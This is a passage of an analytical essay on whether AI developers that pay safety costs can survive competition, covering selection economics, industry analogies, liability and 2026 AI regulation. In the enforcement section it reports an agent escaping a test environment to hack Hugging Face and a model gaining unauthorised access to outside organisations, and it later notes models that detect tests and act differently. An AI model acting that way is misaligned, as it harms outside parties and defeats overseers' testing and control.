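Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict which firms will last even though managers can't know in advance which decision will earn the most. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still moving will be on that road, although nobody chose it for the petrol. If the stations move, different travellers will get through. In the same way, firms that happen to make a profit survive and firms that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended.

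Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, arguing that natural selection helps to justify treating firms as profit maximisers (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Stephen Enke had already argued that where firms compete actively, only those that have almost or completely optimised their position will earn enough to survive. Enke's claim is close to the strict claim, because a developer that pays an avoidable cost hasn't optimised its position.

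Alchian argued that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, and that it earns them by doing better than its actual competitors, who may be far from perfect. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. By this reasoning, a developer with a 1% alignment tax can survive if its rivals waste more than 1% on something else.

Luck also has a large effect on which firms survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. Long survival is therefore weak evidence that a firm is efficient, and early failure is equally weak evidence that it spent too much on safety.

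### What selection favours

Blume and Easley describe a 1982 model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which Friedman's argument works. In the model, prices are fixed, all firms have the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their profits. Profit maximisers then have the most to reinvest, so they eventually dominate the market.

Winter had doubted for years that the argument worked more generally. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls testing it in a dissertation he finished in 1964. He built simple models of an evolving industry and found that the result depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify when selection could favour maximisers.

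Competition can select only practices that some firm tries. Winter points out that large companies mostly set prices, output and inputs by standard procedures and local negotiation, without working out the best choice each time. A safety check that has become part of a company's release routine could last for years because nobody reconsiders it. But that protection is weak in a new industry, where a startup can begin without the check.

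Maximising profit can also make a firm less likely to survive. Blume and Easley describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who studied firms with uncertain earnings. Owners who want the highest expected dividends leave only a limited reserve in the business, and a long enough run of losses will use it up, so firms that keep larger reserves last longer.

The same could be true of a safety method that prevents rare but ruinous losses. Suppose a reckless developer grows 1 percentage point faster than a careful one, but has a 2% chance of ruin each year instead of 0.5%. After 30 years the reckless developer has a 55% chance of still existing, and the careful one 86%. If both survive, the reckless one is about 35% larger, which isn't enough to make up for its higher chance of failure. But the careful developer has this advantage only if developers bear the losses they cause. If recklessness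 mainly harms outsiders, competition doesn't select against it, and a catastrophe that destroys every developer would destroy the careful ones too.

Prices can also change which firms are most profitable. As one kind of firm grows, it bids up the price of what it buys and pushes down the price of what it sells. Blume and Easley (2002) allowed for this and found that inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. If the economy reaches a steady state, only profit maximisers survive, but it may never reach one.

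A firm with market power has another way to survive without maximising profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that it can gain an advantage over its competitors by "spiteful" behaviour, which lowers its own profit but lowers theirs more. Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 10, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If both maximise profit given what the other produces, each makes 30 units and earns 900. If one raises its output to 45 while the other stays at 30, the price falls from 40 to 25, and the first firm earns 675 while the second earns 450.

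A developer might do something similar by supporting a safety standard that costs it 1% and its rivals 2%. It would pay an alignment tax but improve its relative position.

These objections undermine the general rule that only firms that minimise costs survive. But a developer that pays more than its rivals, with nothing to offset the extra cost, will still shrink relative to them, at a rate that is still in question.

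### How long selection takes

If two firms start at the same size and the taxed one's growth rate is *s* lower each year, then after *t* years its size relative to its rival is:

e^(−*st*)

If the taxed firm's annual growth rate is lower than its rival's by *s*, the ratio of its sales to its rival's halves every ln 2 / *s* years. This takes 69 years if *s* is 1 percentage point and about 7 years if *s* is 10 points. The taxed firm would take about 460 years to fall from half of their combined sales to 1% with a 1-point gap, and about 46 years with a 10-point gap. So it can be true that any extra cost eventually drives a firm out, but this is of very little use for predicting the next decade.

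But a 1% tax on costs doesn't necessarily lower growth by 1 point. Suppose both firms charge the same price and grow only by reinvesting profit. A firm that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit has costs of 90 for every 100 of revenue, and a 1% tax raises them to 90.9. Its profit falls 9%, from 10 to 9.1, and its growth rate falls by the same proportion. The table shows how long the taxed firm would take to halve in size relative to an untaxed rival.

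| Profit as a share of revenue, before the tax | Rival grows at 5% a year | Rival grows at 20% a year | Rival grows at 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,386 years | 347 years | 69 years |
| 10% | 154 years | 39 years | 7.7 years |
| 2% | 28 years | 7 years | 1.4 years |

(The growth rates compound continuously.) A small tax is therefore much more dangerous in an industry with thin profits and rapid growth, which describes parts of the AI industry fairly well. But at a 10% profit share and 100% growth, the taxed firm would still lose only about 13% of its relative size over 18 months, the length of the race in Gan's model.

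Reinvested profit isn't the main source of growth for every AI company, either. OpenAI has made heavy losses and depended on investors. Blume and Easley list capital markets as the second way selection could work, since unsuccessful firms may fail to raise money. But investors with mistaken expectations may fund inefficient firms. Investors may also fund a developer with a 1% tax because they like its research or expect tighter regulation.

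Chance makes a small disadvantage hard to detect. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and each firm's growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If one firm's average growth is 1 point lower, it still has about a 46% chance of being larger after ten years. If its average growth is 10 points lower, the chance falls to about 13%.

### Selection among AI systems

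Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to be much faster than selection among firms. If a less restricted system gains 1% on its rival in every round of copying, its share relative to the rival's doubles in about 70 rounds. That takes 70 years with annual rounds, under six years with monthly ones and about 16 months with weekly ones. The outcome then depends on whether less restricted systems have an advantage at all, how large it is and how fast systems are copied.

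In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hendrycks for a model of this kind. Cowen didn't understand how verbal arguments could support such extreme conclusions when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen wanted to know how well tested a model should be before someone announces a figure like that.

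He named two things that a model should include. At least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Cowen doubted that they want ruthless assistants, since few people try to hire ruthless employees. If ruthlessness raises a system's growth by *a* per year, and customers' dislike of it lowers growth by *v*, a restrained system's disadvantage is:

*s* = *a* − *v*

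When *v* is larger than *a*, selection favours restraint. But customers who would avoid a system that might cheat them may still want one that cheats other people for them.

He also wanted the model to include incentive contracts, which would reward an AI for serving its owner well. Economists find that such contracts can work perfectly if the agent is indifferent to risk. An agent that dislikes risk will do less than it should, though often still a fair amount, and people may stop investing in one that does nothing. The perfect result usually assumes that the agent can pay for the losses it causes, which an AI that caused a catastrophe couldn't do. Contracts can also only reward results that somebody can observe.

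### The very long run

Even a tiny disadvantage matters if competition lasts long enough. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would lose power to other values even if researchers had solved technical alignment. He was looking far beyond the next hundred years.

Carlsmith separates two sources of competitive disadvantage that people often treat as one. The first is the extra difficulty of giving an AI good values, and the second is the values themselves. Research could eliminate the first without reducing the second, because an AI that refuses to break certain moral rules may be at a disadvantage however easy it was to train.

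He then considers a reason for optimism, Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that someone with good values can copy whatever a ruthless competitor does to gain resources, and behave differently only when using them. A developer could therefore copy a rival's chips, pricing and training methods, and its only disadvantage would be the part of the safety cost it can't avoid.

The assumption fails against what Carlsmith calls locust-like values. A locust wants only to consume resources and spread as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse to do. If a 1% advantage compounded over 1,000 such steps, the locust would end up about 21,000 times ahead. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require constraining competition a good deal, which carries serious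 risks of its own.

One reader replied that locusts probably wouldn't take everything, because in space it may be easier to defend territory than to seize it. The reader put the chance of this at about 80% and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's value.

Another of Carlsmith's distinctions is more useful for AI developers today. In some contests, such as arms races, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, so they all have a reason to agree to stop. Locusts have no such reason, because they want the outcome that others fear. The two developers in the earlier price example are more like the countries in an arms race, so they could accept a rule that imposed the same tax on both.

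### How much inefficiency survives

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity. If competition quickly removed those with higher costs, the survivors would be about equally efficient. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same amounts of labour, capital and materials. In China and India the ratio is more than five to one.

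A small tax looks minor next to these differences. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a cost that lowers a typical American plant's productivity by 1% would move it from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Needing 10% more inputs would move it to about the 35th. Many plants that rank even lower stay open.

But more productive firms are more likely to survive, a finding Syverson calls robust across countries, periods and industries. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, found that earlier studies had understated this effect because they mostly measured output by revenue. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue understates their advantage. When the paper separated prices from quantities, the estimated effects of both efficiency and demand on survival were larger. A firm with higher costs may therefore last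 if customers especially want its product, but its costs matter more than earlier studies suggested.

Ready-mix concrete is a useful test because the product varies little. Collard-Wexler (2007), in *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry*, estimated that plants below the median productivity earned about $316,000 a year less than plants above it. That gap was nearly 18% of the average plant's annual sales of about $1.8 million. A 1% increase in costs would be less than $18,000 a year for a profitable plant of that size.

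About 350 plants closed each year, and about 5,000 stayed open. Even if every closure had come from the less productive half, about 87% of that half would have survived each year. Less productive plants can also lose business without closing. Collard-Wexler cites earlier work that found most productivity growth came from output moving to more efficient plants rather than from closures.

Inefficient plants stay open partly because their owners can't recover the cost of building them. Suppose a new plant needs an operating profit of $200,000 a year to justify its construction. Nobody will build one they expect to earn only $50,000, but an owner whose existing plant earns that much will keep it running. Productivity also changes a lot from year to year, so an owner can't predict much from one bad year. Syverson reports that 60 to 80% of a productivity gap typically remains after one year. At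 those rates, only 8 to 33% would remain after five.

Both reasons apply to AI with some changes. A company that has already trained a model will keep selling it as long as revenue covers the cost of running it, even if a safety measure makes the model slightly less profitable. But the company has to invest again in the next model, and investors can ask whether the safety measure is worth paying for. An alignment tax may also last longer than an ordinary dip in productivity, and if a developer pays it every year as a matter of policy, selection has more time to act on it.

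Competition was also tougher where concrete plants were closer together. According to Collard-Wexler, Syverson found fewer inefficient plants in markets with dense construction activity. AI companies can serve customers almost anywhere, so their market probably resembles a dense concrete market more than a town with a single plant.

### Small costs outside AI

Software security comes closest to an alignment tax, because many protections make programs slower. Programs written in C or C++ can accidentally read or write beyond the memory set aside for some data, and attackers exploit such errors. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey by László Szekeres and colleagues, compared the available defences and found that those that slowed programs by more than roughly 10% tended not to be widely adopted. The most complete protection it covered more than doubled a program's running time. Software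 makers were mostly free to choose which defences to use, so this is evidence for the threshold claim. The 10% figure is also about the same as the one Leike suggested for AI.

But firms don't adopt every protection that slows programs by less than 10%. The C++ community has long held that a feature shouldn't add overhead to programs that don't use it. The usual way to read an item from a C++ list therefore doesn't check that the item exists. A checked version has been available for decades, but programmers have to choose it.

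In November 2024, Google reported that it had turned on such checks across most of its server software, reducing performance by an average of 0.3%. The checks had already exposed more than 1,000 bugs and reduced one common kind of crash by about 30%. No law required them, and because the software ran on Google's own machines, Google experienced both the slowdown and the benefits. The long delay counts against the view that firms readily accept small costs, but competition may not have been the reason for it. Many programmers believed the slowdown was much larger, and better compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine) had reduced it.

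Customers sometimes prefer the slower product. The computer scientist Tony Hoare recalled in 1980 that his team had asked customers in the 1960s whether they wanted to switch off similar checks to make their programs faster. The customers all said no, because they already knew how often the checks caught mistakes.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor design that could let one program read another's secrets. The makers of Linux, Windows and Apple's operating systems all released fixes. Early estimates were that the Meltdown fix slowed Linux by around 5% for typical work and up to 30% in the worst cases. No specific law required these fixes, but cloud companies rent the same machine to different customers and could hardly sell a service that let those customers read each other's data.

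Later that year, Linux developers turned on another Spectre protection by default, which slowed some programs by as much as half. After project leader Linus Torvalds objected, the developers limited it to programs that enabled it or were especially exposed. They kept the fixes that caused smaller slowdowns, which is broadly consistent with the threshold claim.

Pollution control is a better test case for harm to outsiders, because the people who breathe the smoke often aren't the factory's customers. American air quality law imposes stricter rules on counties that exceed pollution limits. In 2012, Michael Greenstone, John List and Syverson estimated that the stricter rules lowered the productivity of polluting plants in those counties by about 4.8%. Many of the plants kept operating, but they took on the extra cost because the law required it.

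The law was stricter in some counties than in others, and this affected where industry grew. Greenstone (2002) estimated that the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years compared with the others. Some of these jobs probably moved to less regulated counties, so the country as a whole may have lost far fewer. The comparison between counties is the relevant one for a developer whose rivals don't carry the alignment tax, and it shows that a cost of a few per cent can shift a lot of business without eliminating the firms that bear it.

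The Ford Pinto is the standard example of a company refusing a small cost. A California appeals court found that improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected the fuel tank in a rear collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The car sold for about $2,000, so they would have cost less than 1% of its price. Ford had decided against such changes to save money, and no federal standard for rear collisions applied to the car when it went on sale.

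However, an often-cited Ford memo isn't evidence that the company priced its customers' lives when it designed the Pinto. The memo compared a cost of $11 per vehicle with the value of the lives that spending would save, but the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that it was about fuel leaks when cars roll over. Ford wrote it for the federal regulator, and it covered all American cars and light trucks, not just the Pinto. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall safety record was fairly ordinary for a small car, although it did worse in rear-end fires. The court's findings still show that Ford rejected a cheap safety improvement.

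These cases count against the strict claim, because software companies accepted costs well above zero without a law requiring their rivals to do the same. They also count against the idea that a low cost is enough, because where firms accepted costs voluntarily, the harm usually threatened their own systems or customers. Pollution control is the clearest case of firms paying to protect strangers, and the law required it.

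### When small costs add up

A developer may accept each safety measure because it costs only 1%, and end up with a total that it can't afford. Twenty measures that each add 1% to costs raise them by:

1.01²⁰ − 1 ≈ 22%

If customers and investors tolerate a total extra cost of 10%, only nine of these measures fit within the limit. If each cost 0.3%, like Google's checks, 31 would fit. Selection depends on a firm's total costs, so a rival that drops all 20 measures gains a large advantage even though each one seemed too cheap to matter.

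Old measures can become cheaper, though. Suppose a developer adds one measure every year, each initially costing 1% of its original budget, and its engineers cut the cost of every existing measure by a tenth each year. The total will rise towards 10% but never exceed it. If they halve the cost each year, the limit is 2%. If they don't reduce it at all, the total passes 10% in the eleventh year.

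## Whether laws and liability make every developer pay

Factories paid for pollution controls because the law made them, and governments could also make AI developers use safety methods. The argument that any alignment tax loses depends on rivals being free to avoid the tax. If the law requires a safety method, a developer can gain an advantage by skipping it only if it escapes punishment.

### What changes when everyone pays

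In the earlier market with a price elasticity of 5, a developer's share fell from 50% to 47.5% when it alone raised its price by 1%. If a rule makes both raise their prices by 1%, neither becomes cheaper than the other, so each keeps half the market. Buyers may use slightly less AI overall, but if total sales fall by 1% for each 1% rise in price, each developer loses about 1% of its sales instead of 5%. If the rule costs one developer more than the other, only the difference shifts their market shares.

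Liability works differently. It makes a company compensate the people it harms, so an externality becomes one of the company's own costs. In the example with identical products, the unsafe product cost 1.00 to supply, the safe one cost 1.01, and the unsafe one did 0.05 of harm to outsiders. If the victims recover a share *q* of their losses, the unsafe product's true cost is:

1.00 + 0.05*q*

This is more than 1.01 once *q* exceeds 20%. The safe developer can then undercut its rival, even if nearly 80% of the harm goes uncompensated.

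Liability is much weaker against a catastrophe, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. A safety measure that lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion a year to society. But if the company is valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May 2026, the measure reduces its shareholders' expected losses by at most $0.97 billion a year. If the measure cost $2 billion a year, they would have a financial reason to refuse it, even though it would be worth five times that to society.

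Victims also have to show who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. A harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and several companies, from the model's developer to the business that used it, may share responsibility.

The same report describes the market failure behind the argument about competition. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and companies that invest heavily in safety may be at a disadvantage against faster rivals. This supports the threshold claim better than the strict one, because the report describes a disadvantage that heavy investment "may" cause.

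Developers could also agree to accept the same tax, but competition law makes this risky. If two rivals jointly adopt a more expensive method and their prices rise, an antitrust authority may see this as an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even the possibility of an investigation can deter useful cooperation, and proposes legal protection for such cooperation. A government avoids this problem by imposing the rule itself. Felstead gives the EU's AI Act as an example of a law that raises the minimum standard for everyone.

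### Industries where regulation ended a race

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this remedy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept that safer companies can lose to riskier ones, but they consider this an old problem with familiar solutions. They list American steamboats, mines, meatpackers, clothing factories and early aviation as industries that raced to the bottom on safety. Companies in these industries could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents, and customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the race goes away" once regulation makes companies bear that cost.

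To make every developer bear the alignment tax, regulators can inspect how a company works, hold it liable for the results, or require labels and certificates that tell buyers what they are getting.

Steamboat regulation is an encouraging example, but it came slowly. Boilers had been exploding since the 1810s. According to the historian John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which made owners test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. Accidents became less common, though the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865 still killed more than 1,000 people. A delay of about four decades would be far too long if AI developers were racing towards something irreversible.

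Aviation is a mixed case too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators have held AI in aircraft to the existing safety standards, and can penalise companies that fall short. But Boeing was already in one of the world's most regulated industries when it rushed out the 737 MAX, the aircraft in the two crashes mentioned earlier. The American regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification. Regulation did not prevent the crashes, but it did make Boeing pay afterwards. Regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the company lost many billions of dollars.

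The essay also covers only part of the worry about alignment. It leaves out military AI, treats catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and focuses more on how companies use AI than on how they develop it. A reader who expects the main danger to come from the model itself, perhaps before anyone sells it, can accept everything in the essay about meatpacking and still doubt that the same approach will work in time.

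### Four self-driving car companies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars and think safety partly explains why some succeeded more than others. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results. Critics often accused Tesla of testing unfinished software on its customers, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety. By 2025 Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close, Uber had sold its unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

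Four companies are too few to establish that. If safety had nothing to do with success, the safest of the four would still come first a quarter of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also chose the companies after they knew most of the outcomes, and an accident can make a company's culture look worse in hindsight. Money is another possible explanation. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and a company with a rich parent can afford both to be patient and to outlast its rivals.

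The details of the two failures are better evidence than the correlation. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber stopped testing on public roads for months and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented the accident, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. The accidents hurt both companies, though both were also losing a lot of money.

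Cruise's failure shows the effect of law more than the effect of customers. The essay calls the role of regulation "small but helpful", but also says that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. Without a regulator able to take its cars off the road, Cruise might have kept expanding.

Waymo has stayed ahead since then, and Smith and Wansley describe it in *Regulating Robotaxis* as the American market leader. They explain that regulators could demand more from robotaxi companies than from ordinary motorists, including extra incident reports and more insurance, because a few fleet owners can follow complicated rules more easily than millions of drivers can and represent fewer voters. The same is true of the few companies that build the most advanced AI models, although Smith and Wansley warn that new rules become harder to impose once a technology is popular.

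Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred them from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. It was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

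The suspension is good evidence that a regulator can penalize a company for unsafe behaviour before anyone gets hurt. It also complicates the claim that safety brings success, because the company that lost access to the freeways had the strongest reputation for safety.

Social media turned out differently, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car hits someone, people can usually establish which company's car it was and whether it malfunctioned, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. AI will cause harms of both kinds. If an agent deletes a company's database, people can usually trace the cause, as with a car crash. But if a model leaves subtle flaws in the code it writes, nobody may ever connect the damage to the developer's decision to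 save money on alignment.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the most demanding law, the AI Act. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (those advanced enough to do large-scale harm) to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among these risks, so the requirements cover at least some alignment work.

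The law doesn't require developers to use a particular method. A voluntary code, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it commit to defining an acceptable level of risk, reducing risk to that level, and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with a model. These commitments go well beyond disclosure, but a developer that accepts more risk can still spend less on safety than a cautious rival, unless the EU's AI Office objects.

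The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to examine models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first test followed that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

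OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had fined neither.

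American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. Developers choose what to commit to in the framework, but the state can penalise them for not following it. This makes voluntary commitments binding, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to commit to less.

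New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part most likely to have forced a developer to accept a large alignment tax. The governor negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the two laws closer together.

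The federal government has relied on looser arrangements. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework, under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

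| Measure | What it asks of developers | Does it require them to reduce risk? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents | Yes, by a method they choose | 3% of turnover or €15 million, and limits on sales |
| California's act | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | Only as far as their framework promises | $1 million per violation |
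| New York's act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Only as far as their framework promises | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US order of June 2026 | Give the government early access | No | None, because access is voluntary |
| US export controls | Obey restrictions on a particular model | Only if the government makes it a condition | Withdrawal of the model |

The export controls imposed the largest immediate cost on a developer, but they didn't make every developer pay. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models while its rivals kept selling theirs. Those 19 days are about two and a half times the delay that a 1% tax on research speed caused over two years in the earlier example, but lost sales don't necessarily slow research. A government that intervenes case by case can hurt one company without giving the others a clear rule to follow.

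### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of an average "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having compliance verified. The total is 5.3% to 8.5% of the system's value, close to the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive for a company paying alone. If every supplier has to spend this much, most should be able to raise their prices and survive. Suppliers don't have to spend it yet, because the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports.

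Those figures don't apply to the most advanced general-purpose models, whose developers pay mainly for staff and testing. If compliance took 100 people at $500,000 each and another $50 million of computing and outside evaluation, it would cost $100 million a year. At the pace of its second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $46 billion. Compliance would therefore cost it about 0.2% of revenue, compared with 20% for a company with revenue of $500 million.

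A fixed cost therefore improves the relative position of large companies. Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller companies, but then some rivals are free of the tax. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Bengio and colleagues add that computing thresholds for training may become less useful, because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

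The penalties are small by comparison with these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine in California equals about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. In the EU, the maximum fine would be roughly $1.4 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI at their 2026 sales rates. If a safety method costs a share *c* of annual revenue, the fine is a share *F*, and the chance of receiving it is *p*, then a developer that cares only about money will comply when:

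*pF* > *c*

If the fine is 3% of revenue, a method that costs 1% is worth adopting only when the developer expects at least a one in three chance of being fined each year. A method that costs 4% would not be worth adopting even if the fine were certain. The Commission's power to restrict sales is a much stronger threat, since losing the European market would cost far more than 3%.

### Who and what the rules miss

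The AI Act leaves an important gap by exempting research, testing and development of models that aren't yet on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the exemption also appears in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Testing in real-world conditions isn't exempt, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. Yet Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that may come from a model's development. Lawyers can reasonably interpret these provisions differently, and the summer's two breaches may force the Commission to choose an interpretation.

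The exemption matters little in competition for customers, because a developer has to comply before it sells anything in the EU. It matters much more in a race to build the most advanced AI, because a company may have very few obligations under EU law while it uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Both breaches happened before the companies had deployed anything in the relevant sense, which also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on regulating use over development.

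Enforcement will probably be uneven. Shortly before the new enforcement powers began, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office were working on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National authorities enforce many of the rules on other AI systems, but Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office to contact. Gao also quotes a leading member of the European Parliament who complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

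The AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, which makes rivals abroad less of a problem. Suppose a developer makes 20% of its sales in the EU and keeps half of that revenue as gross profit. Leaving the EU market would cost it gross profit worth 10% of its worldwide revenue, so it would do better to stay and adopt a safety method on all its models if the method cost less than that. But it might instead sell Europeans a separate version, or release models there later. In its home market, it may also face rivals that never sell in the EU and so don't have to pay for the method.

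Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may hesitate to slow their countries' developers if others don't, and that companies may move to avoid strict rules. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for such a race, because the country that tolerates unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents. They compare AI to nuclear power, where local fear of accidents held the industry back, rather than to nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a faulty medical system, which mostly harms people where it is used, better than an AI agent that can break into computers anywhere. Nuclear accidents can also affect other countries, as when fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe.

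Laws are harder to enforce on open models. A government can regulate the company that publishes one and the businesses that host it, but it can't recall the copies, and users can train away the safety features. Publishing a model can also remove another developer's duty to pay for security. The EU's code exempts a developer from its commitment on protecting a model from theft if someone has already published a more capable one. This is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead.

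The hardest problem is checking whether a developer has paid the alignment tax. An inspector in 1852 could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure and see whether it held. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Some models can also detect tests and behave differently during them. A law could require developers to use 5% of their computing power for alignment, but they could use it on work that achieves nothing, and a regulator would struggle to prove that they had.

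Legislators have instead required things that outsiders can check more easily, such as published plans, test results, and security and incident reports. These requirements can still help, because a company that must report an escaped agent has more reason to prevent the next escape, and regulators learn which precautions failed. But if two developers file equally good documents and only one has done the expensive work of making its model safe, the other still has lower costs.

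## What AI developers have done when safety cost them something

When regulators can't tell whether a developer has taken on the alignment tax, much depends on whether the developer wants to. The strict claim assumes that developers maximise profit, but some leading companies have legal structures that let them do otherwise. Since 2023, the leading companies have repeatedly had to choose between adopting a safety measure and saving the money or time it would require.

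### Who controls the developers

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the company that sells ChatGPT. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, on questions of safety and security, the directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more drastic promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and help it instead, if that rival comes close to building AGI first.

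Anthropic and the company that OpenAI's foundation controls are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Directors can therefore choose a safer and less profitable product without breaking their duty to shareholders. But nobody can easily make them do so, because only shareholders can sue over how they balance these interests. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

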